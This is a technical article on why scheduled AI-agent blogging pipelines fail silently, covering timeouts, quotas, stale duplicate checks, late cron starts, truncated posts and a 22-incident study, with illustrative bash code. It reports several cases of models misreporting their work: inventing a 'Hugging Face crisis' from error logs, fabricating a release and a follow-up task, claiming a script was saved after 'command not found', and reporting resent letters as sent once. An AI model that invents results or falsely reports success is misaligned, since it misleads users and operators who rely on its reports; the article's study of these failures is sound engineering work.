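A run that starts properly can still stop after writing a post but before uploading it. One agent-run blog published nothing for nine days, although its jobs started on time and wrote their posts. By the blog's own account, the jobs saved the drafts in a holding folder, then hit a time limit before they could move them to the site and push. The system logged the errors where nobody read them and sent notifications to a Telegram chat that no longer existed. The failure was discovered when somebody asked what had happened to the blog.

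The push comes last, so a time limit that is even slightly too short stops the run before it publishes. The next scheduled run won't fix this if it starts a new post and needs just as long. The blog's planned fixes included longer time limits and saving a copy of each draft in the site's posts folder. The copies would have preserved the finished drafts, but a later push could also publish a draft that a timeout had cut off halfway.

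An agent can also fill its context window before it finishes a task. Kjetil Furås describes such a case in *Run a Claude Code Agent in Production Without Losing Your Mind*, an account of two weeks with an agent called Koda. Koda ran 21 scheduled tasks on a MacBook, including blog posts, social media and video publishing. For a blog post, it collected analytics, went through past drafts and read its notes on what had worked before. It then started writing the 1,500-word post and reached the token limit in the middle of the draft. Claude Code normally summarizes older material when the window fills, and Furås doesn't say why that failed to help.

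Koda's turn limit stopped other tasks. The default in this setup was 15 turns, and a task that read data, analysed it, drafted something and saved a file used them all. Four tasks crashed with the same error in one morning before Furås noticed. Furås now sets the limit for each task separately and suggests 25 turns for anything that works with files. A limit too close to what a job normally needs will stop ordinary work as well as runaway sessions.

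In another fault, Koda didn't crash but kept reading a notes file from Furås's personal Claude Code setup instead of its own. A setting in the Agent SDK, Anthropic's software for building agents on Claude Code, had loaded Furås's personal CLAUDE.md into Koda's instructions. Koda was following that file, though the fault looked like a hallucination (a model making something up). Furås turned off the loading by setting `settingSources` to an empty list, and added rules to Koda's own instructions to override the inherited paths. For a job that uses `claude -p`, the `--bare` flag prevents the same mix-up.

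Subscription limits are a less obvious reason for a run to fail. From June to August 2026, Marcus's three Desktop tasks ran 61 times in total. Ten runs failed (about 16%), eight of them because the account had used up its weekly allowance. One week's team report never appeared. These tasks looked up bugs and wrote internal reports, so the percentage doesn't apply to a blog. But a blog would probably also miss several posts in a row, because once the allowance is used up, every run fails until it resets.

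At about 10 a.m. each day, Furås's account reaches a shorter limit that resets a few hours later. Several tasks can fail together before it resets. Koda tries again after five minutes. Furås says this usually works, which is hard to reconcile with a limit that lasts for hours.

Diario TI's *Claude Code incorpora un margen de cierre al agotar la cuota* reports that on 25 September 2026 Anthropic announced a small extra allowance for tasks under way when the five-hour quota runs out. Claude Code uses this allowance, which counts against the weekly limit, to reach a sensible stopping point. Pro subscribers get it once a week, while Max and Team Premium subscribers get it every time. Anthropic doesn't promise that the task will finish, so a blog might still be left with a half-written draft. The announcement also doesn't cover the weekly limit that stopped eight of Marcus's runs. The 06:00 example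 is billed through an API key, so it doesn't draw on these quotas.

### Saving each part so that the next run can finish

After the draft ran out of room in the context window, Furås split the job into steps. Each step saves its result in a drafts folder, where the next step reads it. Every session then starts with an almost empty context window and reads only the files it needs. If a session fails, the earlier results are still on disk.

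The example wrapper can also work this way, but the cleanup in step 4 would currently delete the saved work. That cleanup skips folders listed in the repository's `.gitignore` file, so the code below assumes that `.gitignore` lists `work/`. The code replaces steps 5 and 6 of the wrapper and, like the original, is an illustration.

```bash
. "$HOME/.config/blog-agent.env"
work="work/$day"; mkdir -p "$work"

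part() {
  [ -s "$work/$1.md" ] && return 0     # an earlier run finished it
  [ -s "prompts/$1.md" ] || return 1   # never send an empty prompt
  rm -f "$work/$1.tmp"
  timeout --kill-after=1m 7m claude --bare -p "$(cat "prompts/$1.md")
Today is $day. Earlier results are in $work. Save yours as $work/$1.tmp." \
    --append-system-prompt-file CLAUDE.md \
    --permission-mode acceptEdits --permission-prompts none \
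    --max-turns 30 --max-budget-usd 1 \
    --output-format stream-json --verbose \
    < /dev/null >> "$run.jsonl" 2>> "$run.err" &&
  [ -s "$work/$1.tmp" ] && mv "$work/$1.tmp" "$work/$1.md"
}

part research && part draft && part edit ||
  finish 70 "stopped partway, results so far are in $work"
cp "$work/edit.md" "$post"
echo "$day $(head -n 1 "$post")" >> state/topics.md
```

Claude saves each result under a temporary name. The script gives it the final name only if Claude exits normally and the file isn't empty, so the script never treats a draft cut off by a timeout as finished. If the 05:00 run finishes the research but fails during the draft, the 05:30 run finds `research.md`, skips the research and starts on the draft. If all three parts succeed and only the push fails, the second run can publish the post without calling the model.

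The last line of the code adds the new post to the topic list, which Claude did in the original wrapper. If Claude still did this while editing, and the push then failed, the cleanup at 05:30 would undo the change to the list. The second run would skip the editing because `edit.md` already existed, and would publish the post without its list entry.

If runs fail purely by chance, saving the finished parts helps only a little. Suppose the whole writing job fails one time in ten and the blog gets two attempts each morning. If the second attempt starts from nothing, both fail on 1% of days. If the job has three equally reliable parts and the second attempt keeps the finished ones, both fail on about 0.7% of days, which saves roughly one post a year.

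The gain is much larger when the cause of failure is the same every day. A single session that needs 30 minutes and gets 25 will fail every morning, however often the timer starts it. If the operator splits it into three ten-minute parts and keeps the 25-minute limit, the first attempt finishes two parts and the second finishes the third. Each part must also fit within its own limit, which the code above sets at seven minutes, so ten-minute parts would need a longer one.

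Resuming is safe for files because writing the same file twice does no harm, but sending something twice can. In a test Marcus describes, a session was sending a series of letters when Marcus forcibly stopped it at the third. A new session sent the first three again and reported that each had gone out only once. The example avoids this because nothing leaves the server until the final push, and the wrapper checks for today's post before it begins. If a pipeline also copies the post to other sites, ordinary code outside the conversation must record each upload.

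Repeated attempts also cost money when the cause of the failure is outside the agent. Marcus ran one test with a data source that was permanently down. Claude correctly reported each time that it couldn't finish, but the next trigger started another paid attempt. Marcus therefore had the scheduler write a file named `STOP` after two failures in a row. On the third trigger, the scheduler found the file, didn't start Claude, and left a note for a person.

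None of this would have helped Idapixl, whose script never reached Claude. It also would not have corrected the instructions Koda inherited, which would have applied to every part of a divided job.

### Three diaries of working pipelines

Three operators reported on a fixed period of publishing rather than on a breakdown. Their reports should give a better idea of how often posts go missing and whether dividing the work helps, but nobody else has checked their figures.

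*7-Day AI Content Pipeline*, by Jackson Studio, covers 15 to 21 February 2026. Cron jobs started a Claude agent that chose topics and wrote posts, and a script checked the posts before they went to Dev.to and the studio's own blog. The agent wrote 16 posts, and the pipeline published 14. Dev.to's API failed twice. On 16 February it refused a post because of a rate limit, and the pipeline published the post through a web browser instead. On 18 February the whole site was down for about 40 minutes, so the browser failed too and the pipeline skipped the post.

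The skipped post already existed as a finished file. A separate step that retried publishing an hour later would probably have succeeded. Jackson Studio preferred skipping the post to retrying forever, but a fixed number of later attempts would have avoided both.

The week's table doesn't explain the other missing post. It shows three posts generated and two published on 16 February, even though the one that Dev.to refused did go out through the browser. The checking script also rejected two posts that week for being too short, and Jackson Studio doesn't say whether the 16 posts include them. A person improved five others before they went out, so the week wasn't fully unattended.

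Another reason for caution is that the agent may have drafted the diary under an instruction to include a specific failure or a surprising result. That instruction is in the prompt the studio published, and the pipeline's output includes the studio's posts about the pipeline. Even if every number is right, 16 posts are too few for a precise estimate. With two lost, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of lost posts runs from about 2% to 38%.

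In *I Let AI Run My Blog for a Month*, Harjo describes giving an agent the publishing schedule of two sites for thirty days. Both sites had daily deadlines, and nobody was supposed to step in at publishing time. Harjo calls the reality "messier" but gives no count of failures in the Dev.to version. That version reads like the output of a template that nobody checked, because it repeats its introduction as a list of key takeaways and ends by calling the author's own experiment "a signal worth watching in 2026".

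*Autonomous AI Content Pipeline*, Chedal's report on a pipeline at the company Fountain City, provides the best support for dividing the work. In an early version, a single agent did the research, writing, review and publishing in one session. Its context window filled up, quality fell with each task, and nobody could tell where things had gone wrong. The company replaced it with several agents that each do one job and pass a specific result to the next. Koda's blog job failed for much the same reason, and as far as their accounts show, the two operators arrived at the same fix independently.

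In the most recent four weeks, the new version produced 20 blog posts, seven new pages and nine sets of edits to existing pages. Chedal estimates the cost at about $24 an item, with roughly $12 for the models, $2 for the server and tools, and $10 for ten minutes of a person's time. This excludes the work of building the system, which still takes about an hour a day.

Chedal says that the company published every article that reached the final review. But a person approves each article before publication, and Chedal doesn't say how many runs failed or had to restart before reaching review, so this doesn't give a success rate for unattended runs. The review can also delay publication by days, even when research and writing take only 20 minutes.

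Dividing the work also created new places for it to go wrong. The most common failure in Chedal's pipeline occurs when the research agent finds too little and passes it on anyway, so the writing agent produces something shallow or padded. The example code above would miss this because it checks only that the file exists and that the next step can read it. Chedal's pipeline now tests whether the research is sufficient before writing begins. In other cases, the image step timed out without an error and the pipeline carried on, so published articles had placeholders instead of pictures.

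## One publishing agent's stale checks, late starts and cut-off posts

Retrying a failed run is safe only if the new run can detect whether the old one published. The wrapper for the 06:00 blog checks the git repository for today's file. An agent that publishes through a platform's API needs another method, and the obvious one is to request a list of the account's posts. Unmanned Ops (2026), a pseudonymous account on Dev.to, describes how that method failed for its own unattended agent, but doesn't name the platform the agent publishes to or provide logs.

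### A list that was six hours behind

Before each post, the agent requested the list and published the new post only if it wasn't already there. One morning the list lacked the three newest posts, although they had been live for more than six hours and anyone could open them in a browser. The response had status code 200, which means success, and the list was in the correct format.

The request even included a cache-busting parameter, a changing value in the address that makes a cache treat each request as new. Unmanned Ops points out that this works only on caches that store their copies by address. It doesn't help when a platform is slow to copy new posts between its databases or to rebuild its lists. The forum thread *Cannot seem to publish post* describes the database delay on the blogging platform Write.as, which saved new posts in a main database but displayed them from copies that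 didn't have them yet. A user had tried to publish the same post twice by the time a reply explained this.

A duplicate check depends on exactly the part of the list that such a delay removes. Suppose the list is always six hours behind:

1. At 05:10, a run publishes today's post and then stops with an error.
2. At 05:30, the timer starts a second run, which requests the list.
3. The list includes nothing published after 23:30 the previous evening.
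4. The second run doesn't find today's post, so it publishes the post again.

If the account had 200 posts and the list lacked three, the list would be 98.5% complete but still useless to the second run. It would be correct by noon, long after the retry had ended.

Unmanned Ops fixed this by having the job that publishes a post also write a local record of it. The record doesn't have to pass through the platform's databases, so a run that starts a minute later can read it. The agent now relies on this record for recent posts. It still uses the platform's list for older ones, because the list can include a post that a failed run published but never recorded.

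Unmanned Ops also suggests saving the time of each request with the answer, so that the agent can see how old its information is. That wouldn't have helped here, because the agent had only just fetched the list and the data in it was already six hours old.

A local record can also be incomplete. Alien Brain Trust's *Building in Public* (2026) describes a bot that drafts three blog posts every Saturday. For three weeks in a row, one of the three was the same article, because the bot compared new ideas with local files but not with open pull requests (proposed changes not yet merged). The bot now checks both.

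### Whether the agent published a duplicate

Unmanned Ops never clearly says whether the agent published anything twice. Its 27 September entry says the agent doesn't find the item, concludes that it doesn't exist, and "publishes again", which could describe a real duplicate or just what the code would do. Its 1 October entry says of the same incident, "Nothing terrible happened to us."

The stale list was reported, but no entry identifies a post that went out twice. The incomplete list would have caused a duplicate only if the agent had then tried to publish one of the three missing posts. The Dev.to profile of Unmanned Ops doesn't show the same title twice, but a duplicate is still possible because the agent may publish elsewhere and an operator can delete one.

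Four of the twelve entries from 17 September to 3 October describe the incident, and several older titles on the profile seem to refer to it too. All four entries mention three missing posts and a delay of more than six hours, so they count as one observation.

### Project Nomad's writing bot and publishing bot

Two runs that start close together can also read an out-of-date record. *Dispatch* reports that this happened to projectnomad on two consecutive days. A Claude agent writes that account as part of an openly labelled experiment in running a business, and says that every failure it reports is in the public git history.

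A scheduled Claude Code session wrote articles and committed them to a queue in a git repository. A GitHub Actions workflow took the first unpublished article from the queue, sent it to Dev.to, and then saved the article's address in a registry file. The workflow ran every day at 06:47 UTC and also whenever somebody pushed a new article. The Claude Code session pushed one every morning, so the workflow ran immediately and then again at 06:47.

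Sometimes the second run began before the first had saved its change to the registry. Both runs then found the same article marked as unpublished, and both sent it. Dev.to accepted one copy and refused the other with the error "canonical url has already been taken". A canonical URL is the address listed as an article's original location, and Dev.to doesn't let two articles have the same one.

That rule prevented a duplicate. Other publishing software is less strict. In *wp_insert_post() can result in duplicate post data*, a bug report for the blogging software WordPress, henry.wright writes that two identical calls close together can create two posts, because the check for an existing post can be out of date by the time WordPress saves the new one. Ayrshare warns customers of its posting service in *dealing with duplicate posts* that its check can miss a duplicate when two requests arrive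 at exactly the same time.

Project Nomad removed the push trigger, which left one publishing run a day. Making the second run wait for the first wouldn't have been enough by itself, because GitHub gives each run the version of the repository that triggered it. The second run could still have read the old registry.

The refused request had also left the registry with an empty address for a live article, so later runs would have kept trying to publish it. After such a refusal, the script now fetches the account's published articles, finds the right one by title and saves its address. But if that list updates as slowly as the one Unmanned Ops used, it won't yet include an article published a few minutes earlier. The refusal shows that an article with that canonical URL exists, so the script could mark the article as published straight away and look up its address later.

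### Publishing twice or not publishing

When an agent can't determine whether an earlier attempt worked, it can try again and risk a duplicate, or stop and risk a missing post. According to Davidovič's *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron*, Google generally prefers its internal scheduler to skip a job rather than risk running it twice, because someone can run a skipped job later but can't take back a duplicate newsletter. The job's owner has to notice that it didn't run, so Davidovič tells owners to monitor their jobs.

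Google Cloud makes the opposite choice for Cloud Scheduler, the service it sells to customers. It promises to run each job at least once, warns that in rare cases a job may run more than once, and leaves it to customers to make sure repeated runs do no harm.

For a blog, the better choice depends on whether posts also go out by email. An owner can delete a second copy from the website in a minute, but can't delete it from subscribers' inboxes. If every post is emailed, it makes sense to skip the uncertain post and alert a person.

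### A crash between publishing and recording

Unmanned Ops's local record doesn't remove this choice, because the agent can't publish a post on someone else's platform and write its own record in a single step. Suppose the 06:00 blog moves to a platform with an API. At 05:20:00 the script sends the post, and two seconds later the platform stores it, but the server loses power before the script can write its record. The server restarts in time for the 05:30 run, which finds no local record of the post. The platform's list is six hours behind, so the post isn't there either, and the run publishes a duplicate.

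If the script wrote its record before sending the post, a crash between the two steps would leave a record of a post that was never sent. The 05:30 run would then skip that post, and the blog would have no post that day.

A lost connection causes the same uncertainty without a crash. Microsoft's documentation for Accordant, a testing tool, gives the example of a request to create an account that times out. Either the request never arrived, or the account was created and only the reply was lost. The tool keeps both possibilities open until a later read rules one out. If the list of posts is slow to update, finding the post there proves that it exists, but the agent can't conclude anything from its absence until the delay has passed.

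A stable post identifier avoids the problem. The script chooses it before the first attempt and sends the same one with every retry. If the platform rejects a second post with that identifier, a retry can't create a duplicate, and the script can treat the rejection as confirmation that an earlier attempt succeeded.

| Method | Crash before the platform stores the post | Crash after the platform stores the post |
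|---|---|---|
| Publish, then record | The next run publishes it: one post | The next run publishes it again: two posts |
| Record, then publish | The next run skips it: no post | The next run skips it: one post |
| Same identifier on every attempt | The next run publishes it: one post | The platform refuses the repeat: one post |

The date is a good basis for a daily post's identifier. Unkey, a software company, does this for its own scheduled jobs. Its setup guide uses `my-job-$(date -u +%Y-%m-%d)`, which gives every attempt on the same UTC day the same key. A title is worse because an agent that rewrites the post on the second attempt may also change the title, and the platform would then treat the second attempt as a new post.

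The identifier should use the date the job was due, because a late start can push the job into the next day. If Monday's job is due at 23:45 but starts at 00:15 and uses the current date, it takes Tuesday's identifier. Tuesday's job then starts on time, finds its identifier already in use and publishes nothing. Davidovič similarly advises including the scheduled time in the name of each launch in Google's scheduler.

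### Different causes with the same log line

Unmanned Ops found the same uncertainty elsewhere in its logs. On some mornings the agent reported that its work queue was empty. There might have been nothing to do, or the program that fills the queue might not have run, or it might have hit an error and returned an empty list. The log line was the same in all three cases, and the run counted as a success.

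The program that fills the queue now has to report how many candidates it examined and how many qualified. "Examined 40, accepted 0" means only that nothing qualified that day, while "examined 0" suggests that the input is missing. If there is no report, the agent stops with an error.

A related mistake kept another operator, Deva, from posting for three days. *My content engine went silent for three days* explains that the timer started the program at 9:00, but the program's own settings had the post due at 9:05. The program found nothing due, logged nothing and returned exit code 0, even though posts were waiting in the queue. Deva now starts the program every ten minutes, and it checks whether a post is due.

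Approvals caused a similar problem. One of Unmanned Ops's runs asked a person for a decision, waited and gave up, and the log showed only that the step had failed. The reviewer might have rejected the draft, which would then need fixing, or the request might have expired when nobody was there to see it, which would mean changing the schedule. The agent now records refusals and timeouts separately. Unmanned Ops also lists its reviewers among the things a run depends on, with the hours when each reviewer can be reached.

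Retries can hide a service that is getting worse. Unmanned Ops describes a hypothetical service that fails on one call in 50 and later on one call in ten. Suppose a daily run makes one call and retries once if it fails, and the two attempts fail independently. At first, both fail on one day in 2,500, or about once in seven years. After the decline, both fail on one day in 100, which is still only three or four times a year. But days that need a retry rise from about seven a year to about 36. The agent now logs the number of attempts next to the result, so its operator can see the change before retries stop being enough.

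### Jobs that depend on the clock for their order

Unmanned Ops had a daily job set for six in the morning, but it started up to tens of minutes late, depending on how busy the platform's scheduler was. This did no harm by itself, but the pipeline also had one job that gathered material and another, set for half an hour later, that used it, and it relied only on their scheduled times to keep them in order.

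Suppose the research job is due at 05:00 and takes ten minutes, and the writing job is due at 05:30. If the research job starts 25 minutes late, it finishes at 05:35, after the writing job has started on time and found either no research or yesterday's. Both jobs can finish without an error, and the blog gets an empty post or old news. If both jobs start 25 minutes late, nothing goes wrong, so the fault may appear on some days and not others with no change to the code.

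Delays this long happen on GitHub Actions, though Unmanned Ops doesn't say which scheduler it uses. Upptime's *GitHub Actions workflow not triggering at scheduled time* (2021) quotes a GitHub partner who said that runs usually start 3 to 10 minutes late, and sometimes more than an hour late. On one morning in May 2025, a software fault delayed about 11% of workflow runs by an average of 44 minutes, according to GitHub (2025). Load from scheduled jobs caused another incident, which delayed about 23% of runs at its peak, by 11 minutes on average, according to GitHub's *Run start delays in Actions* (2026). The delays also affected GitHub Pages, which rebuilds many blogs after a push, so a post could have appeared late even if the agent had pushed it on time.

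The order can also break even when every job starts on time. According to Google's *Data Processing Pipelines*, chains of scheduled jobs avoid bottlenecks as long as the number of jobs and their relative speeds stay uniform. A research job that grows from ten minutes to 35 would overrun the same half-hour gap.

Unmanned Ops now records each job's start time and delay to establish a normal range of delays. An alarm for a missing post has to allow for the same range. Unmanned Ops also recommends that the later job check for the earlier job's output instead of relying on the clock. For a daily blog, the job should also check that the output has today's date. The divided version of the example wrapper avoids the problem because each part starts only after the previous one has succeeded.

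### What the feed can and can't confirm

Unmanned Ops's feed doesn't show the late starts. Over 17 days, Dev.to published all twelve entries within the same 36 seconds of the day, between 20:40:28 and 20:41:04 UTC. These are publication times, so a job could have started late and still published at a fixed time. A different job may also have been the one that started late.

The feed does show another fault, with four of its twelve entries stopping mid-sentence. The 21 September entry, titled as a measurement of how long new posts stay invisible, ends after eleven words without giving the number. The 18 September entry stops in its third sentence, and the 3 October entry stops partway through a word. The 22 September entry is nearly complete but breaks off in its last paragraph. A fifth entry, from 26 September, lacks only its final full stop.

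The text missing from the feed is probably missing from Dev.to too. The profile marks the three shortest entries as one-minute reads and most of the others as three-minute reads, which fits the shortened versions. Too little is missing from the 22 September entry for its reading time to show whether Dev.to has the full text.

None of this shows why the posts are incomplete. The model may have stopped writing early, a program may have lost part of the text before or during publication, or somebody may have edited the posts afterwards. A fixed length limit is unlikely to be the only cause, because one entry breaks off after eleven words and another after several hundred. *My AI Agent Kept Publishing Empty Articles*, by another Dev.to author, sai-builder, describes a more extreme case in which four of six articles in a batch went live with titles, tags and cover images but no text. That case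 is not evidence of what caused the problem at Unmanned Ops.

A script that required the last character to be a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark would have flagged the five incomplete entries and passed the other seven. The example wrapper checks only that the file isn't empty, so it would have published all twelve. Before these entries appeared, Unmanned Ops had advertised beta access to a "pre-publish gate" that it said its own pipeline needed. It isn't clear whether the gate was checking these posts.

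There are also no entries on five days between the first and the last: 24, 25, 28, 29 and 30 September. The agent may have failed on those days, but Unmanned Ops may equally have planned no posts or deleted the posts later. The feed and the profile both end on 3 October. One stored copy of the feed is dated November 2026, which would mean about five weeks without a post. But a search listing dates it to 5 September, before any of its entries existed, so the dates don't establish when the copy was made. A copy made on 4 October would end with the same post even if the agent had published every day since.

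## Twenty-two silent failures in one agent system

Wu's June 2026 study of a personal assistant covers 22 faults, with a written investigation of each, while most accounts of failed runs cover one or two. The assistant was built on OpenClaw, had been running since March 2026, and could use models from eight providers. About 40 scheduled jobs collected material, wrote digests and analyses, and sent them to the user without anyone checking them first.

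By the end of the study, Wu's system had 4,286 unit tests, which test small pieces of code, and 827 governance checks. The governance checks compared the system with written rules, such as rules about which jobs should exist. All the tests and checks passed during most of the incidents.

### Choosing and sorting the incidents

The incidents date from 9 April to 2 June 2026. To count as silent, a failure had to last for some time while the system's indicators showed nothing wrong. Wu also included a few failures that did set off an alert, because the alert gave no useful information about the cause. Wu estimates that another person might have judged two or three of the 22 differently.

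Wu worked with Claude, which served as the system's engineer. They had to write out the whole chain of causes for each incident before repairing anything, though they reconstructed the chains for two early incidents afterwards. They then sorted the incidents into five classes by mechanism.

Class A covers quirks of the environment or platform, where code that works on the developer's machine fails on the one that has to run it. One such quirk disabled the system's watchdog, a job meant to detect when other jobs stopped. The watchdog stayed down for seven days because nothing monitored it. Marcus's Chinese prompt, which turned to gibberish in Windows PowerShell, would also fit this class.

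In Class B failures, one part of the system relies on a wrong assumption about another. One program expected three lines per item in a model's answer and read each field by its position. When the model occasionally left out a line, every later field moved up one place, and users received messages with a row of separator characters as the title. Tests rarely catch this because the programmer writes the test data with the same assumption. In another incident, 12 tests passed on headings in a format the real system never produced.

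Class C covers errors that the system discards or strips of their meaning. An evening digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", which means only that one server got a bad response from another. The main model provider had been failing, and the daytime jobs had used up the backup provider's free quota. The backup provider's reply included the reason, but one program wrapped that reply in a 502 error, the next didn't read the error's contents, and a third kept only the number and the label. As a result, the person who received the alert couldn't tell from it what to fix.

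Wu calls Class D "chained hallucination and fabrication", in which a model turns an error into a believable story. Its four incidents include a false report about Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Class E, the largest with eight incidents, covers forgotten operational steps and faulty diagnostic tools. Wu had written, tested and deployed a new daily analysis, but nobody had added its line to cron's list, so it never ran and left no error in any log. A check before deployment looked for only one of two possible warnings. The program that installed cron's list ignored its own exit code and reported success after cron had rejected the change.

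### How a bad character became a crisis at Hugging Face

A nightly job called "dream" looked for connections among about 290 notes. A model first extracted the main points from the notes in separate calls, and a final call combined them into an analysis. One night it went wrong as follows:

1. Some text from the web contained a lone surrogate, which is half of a two-part code for a single character and isn't valid text by itself.
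2. The program writing the request to the model stopped at the surrogate and left the request incomplete.
3. The software that passed requests to the model rejected it with the error "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. The extraction step logged that error on standard output, the channel on which a program normally returns its results. The script that had started this step saved whatever arrived there as points from the notes.
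5. The final call received a collection of error messages and an instruction to find connections between subjects. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
6. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

There was no such crisis. According to Wu, trouble at a platform was the most likely story to fit a set of error codes. Wu calls output like this "fail-plausible" because the system has turned an internal error into something false that looks like normal work. An ordinary silent failure gives the user nothing, or something visibly broken, but this one gave the user reason to think everything was fine.

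The most important repair was to send log messages to standard error, a separate channel for diagnostics. In a shell script, that takes three characters. This is an illustration, not Wu's code:

```bash
log() { echo "$1"; }        # fault: mixes messages with results
log() { echo "$1" >&2; }    # repair: keeps them apart

points=$(extract_points "$note")
```

The last line saves only standard output, so after the repair an error can't end up among the points. Wu also removed invalid characters from the input and told the models not to treat error messages as material.

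The example wrapper for the 06:00 blog already saves the two channels in separate files. But its agent writes from the owner's notes. If another program gathers those notes, an error saved among them could become the subject of a post. That post could still have the right date, a reasonable length and a proper ending, and pass all the simple checks on the finished file.

The other three fabrications began differently. In one, the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked about something else 36 minutes later, the model said it had received a follow-up task and told the user how to change a Mac's privacy settings. In another, a model read a list of the day's research papers relevant to the user's project, inferred that the project had been released, and announced a version that existed only in an internal file.

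In the remaining case, a simple script produced the false content, not a model. When the model call for a weekly review failed, the script filled the review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it. The result looked normal enough to go unnoticed for weeks.

An agent can also invent results when the error isn't disguised as data. Long's *Your Agent Lied About Running the Code* describes a similar case outside Wu's system, in which a user asked an OpenClaw agent to write a Python script for summarizing a data file. The model received the error message "python: command not found" but still replied with invented statistics and said it had saved the script, which did not exist. Advani measured the same type of error, false success, in benchmark runs.

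Wu later added rules against making things up to every job that calls a model, and labels showing how far each source could be trusted. In the job that had produced the Hugging Face report, the invented patterns these rules targeted fell by 53% to 92%. This compares only that one job before and after the change. Wu presents such rules as the last line of defence, after keeping bad data away from the model.

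### Thirteen hours without a reply

After dealing with an alert, the agent saved a note in HEARTBEAT.md that the task was complete. The agent treated this as an ordinary filename, but the software running it reserved the name. Any content in the file switched on a mode in which the model had to reply with a fixed acknowledgement when nothing needed attention. The gateway, the program that delivered messages to the user, removed this acknowledgement before sending anything.

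For the next 13 hours, the model answered every user message with the acknowledgement, which the gateway removed, so the user received nothing. No component had malfunctioned. Wu now blocks the agent's general file tools from writing to reserved files.

The same thing can happen whenever one action has two meanings. *Eleven Failure Modes from 90 Days of Agent Ops in Production* describes a reminder that appeared on Telegram on time but did not wake the agent it was meant for, because it used the tag for notices and the operator had set up the agent to ignore notices. Marcus's `STOP` file, which keeps a scheduler from starting Claude, could cause a similar accident if Claude could write to the folder where the scheduler looks for it.

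Wu says the shortest silence in the study lasted 13 hours, but also describes a nine-hour gateway outage without explaining the difference. Three alarms failed during the outage. A filter for quiet hours blocked both alert channels, including the one for emergencies. Another program detected the problem but only wrote a warning to a log, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked.

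### Sixty days of failed backups

The longest silent failure affected backups to an external drive on a Mac. They failed with EPERM, the error for an operation the system doesn't permit. Over several weeks, Wu ruled out six explanations, including the drive's format, the files' ownership and a loose connection.

The real cause was a macOS privacy rule. Programs that cron starts don't have Full Disk Access unless the owner grants it, so macOS blocked the backup job from using the drive. It also blocked the tools Wu was using to investigate, which returned empty results that the diagnostic script recorded as normal. Wu found the denials only in the operating system's log. The tools now record "access denied" separately from "nothing found".

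Anyone who runs a publishing job from cron on a Mac could have the same trouble. Typing the command in a terminal isn't a reliable test, because the terminal may have permissions that cron lacks. It is safer to have cron run the diagnostic commands too and to save their error output.

Wu calls this both a 60-day silence and a 60-day investigation, so somebody must have known for part of that time that the backups were failing. The longest time a failure went unnoticed may therefore have been less than 60 days.

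The model that invented a follow-up task had told the user to grant cron Full Disk Access. Weeks later, that turned out to be roughly the right fix for the backups. Wu still counts the advice as a fabrication because the model had no evidence for it.

### Who found the failures, and what the checks could do

A person reading the system's output as an ordinary user found about 70% of the failures. Simple comments led to these discoveries, such as that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis hadn't arrived. Unit tests found almost none, partly because Wu included only silent incidents, and a fault that a test catches before release never becomes one.

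Finding a failure typically took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it. A test or the next run quickly exposed ordinary bugs in the code. The failures that lasted for weeks were in places where no test ran, such as the operating system's permissions or differences between the list of jobs that should exist and the list in cron.

Wu responded by setting aside 30 minutes a week to read the output, with no programming allowed, and continued to find more faults this way than the automatic checks did. Wu also had a model review the previous day's output. It found a fabrication and several other faults, including two bugs in the reviewing job itself. But it once reported that a complete text was cut off, so its reports need checking too.

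Partway through the study, Wu went back over the first 15 incidents to see what the governance checks could have done about them.

| Question about the first 15 incidents | Result |
|---|---|
| Could the existing checks have fully prevented it? | 0 of 15 |
| Could they have given a partial warning? | 2 of 15 |
| Did it involve something that no check had ever covered? | 12 of 15 |
| Do checks added afterwards block at least half of that kind of failure? | 13 of 15 |

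Wu concludes that such checks are good at stopping old failures from returning but poor at predicting new ones. The zero is less informative than it looks, because a failure that the checks prevented would not have produced an incident to include. This selection alone would push the figure close to zero. A fairer measure would also count the failures the checks stopped.

The 13 of 15 figure is Wu's own judgment, with "at least half" as the threshold. It has some support from a test in which Wu deliberately broke the system in 16 ways, ten of them copied from known incidents. The checks eventually caught all 16, but only after Wu filled gaps that the first round had exposed.

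### Triggers, amplifiers and concealers

Wu divides the causes of nearly every incident into three parts. The trigger starts the failure, the amplifier is the design flaw that lets it spread, and the concealer is whatever stops people from noticing. In the Hugging Face case, the surrogate was the trigger, the script that saved log messages as results was the amplifier, and the polished report was the concealer.

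Separating triggers from amplifiers and concealers helps an operator decide what to repair. Removing the surrogate would have fixed that night's job, but the next malformed page or network error could have produced another invented crisis. New triggers will always appear, whereas the amplifiers and concealers are part of the operator's own system and limited in number. According to Wu, every failure that recurred did so after a repair that addressed only the trigger.

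Similarly, the invalid flag triggered Idapixl's six days without a Claude session, and the imitation terminal concealed them. If Idapixl had only removed the flag, the next error would have been just as invisible, so adding the log and Discord messages mattered as much as removing the flag.

Repairing one instance isn't enough if the same mistake can occur elsewhere. Wu fixed a missing import (the line that lets a Python program use a library) in one place, and two days later an automatic editing tool introduced the same mistake into eight other scripts. Wu therefore turned the most important lessons into general rules, and some of the rules into scanners that search all the code for violations. By the end of the study there were 23 rules and 14 scanners, and no failure covered by a scanner had come back, though some scanners had been running for only a few weeks.

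Repairs also caused failures. A retry helper began passing on exit codes it had previously hidden, and twenty scripts set to stop at any error then stopped partway. Another program compared the planned jobs with cron's list and corrected any difference, but a bug made it add duplicate entries three times. On a blog, a duplicate entry could produce a duplicate post. Wu now lets the comparison program report differences but not change anything.

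### Sixty-seven checks that tested nothing

The governance checks also had a silent failure. The program that ran them read each check's code from a particular field in a settings file, but for 67 checks, Wu had put the code under a different field name. For months, the program ran empty code for those checks, got no error, and recorded a pass. If there were already 827 checks at the time, about one in twelve was testing nothing.

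Wu found the problem through sabotage validation, which means testing each new check by creating the fault it should detect, confirming that it raises an alarm, and then undoing the damage. One new check didn't raise the alarm, and Wu found the other 67 while looking for the reason.

An operator can test the example wrapper this way without paying for a model. The wrapper looks for programs in `~/.local/bin` first, so a fake `claude` in that folder will run instead of the real one. The test needs a separate account and a test copy of the repository with its own server, so that nothing reaches the real blog. This fake writes half a sentence and reports success:

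```bash
#!/usr/bin/env bash
echo "Yesterday I finished the search page and then I" \
  > "posts/$(date -u +%F).md"
exit 0
```

The wrapper from the original setup should behave as follows, with the test post removed between attempts.

| What the fake `claude` does | What the wrapper does |
|---|---|
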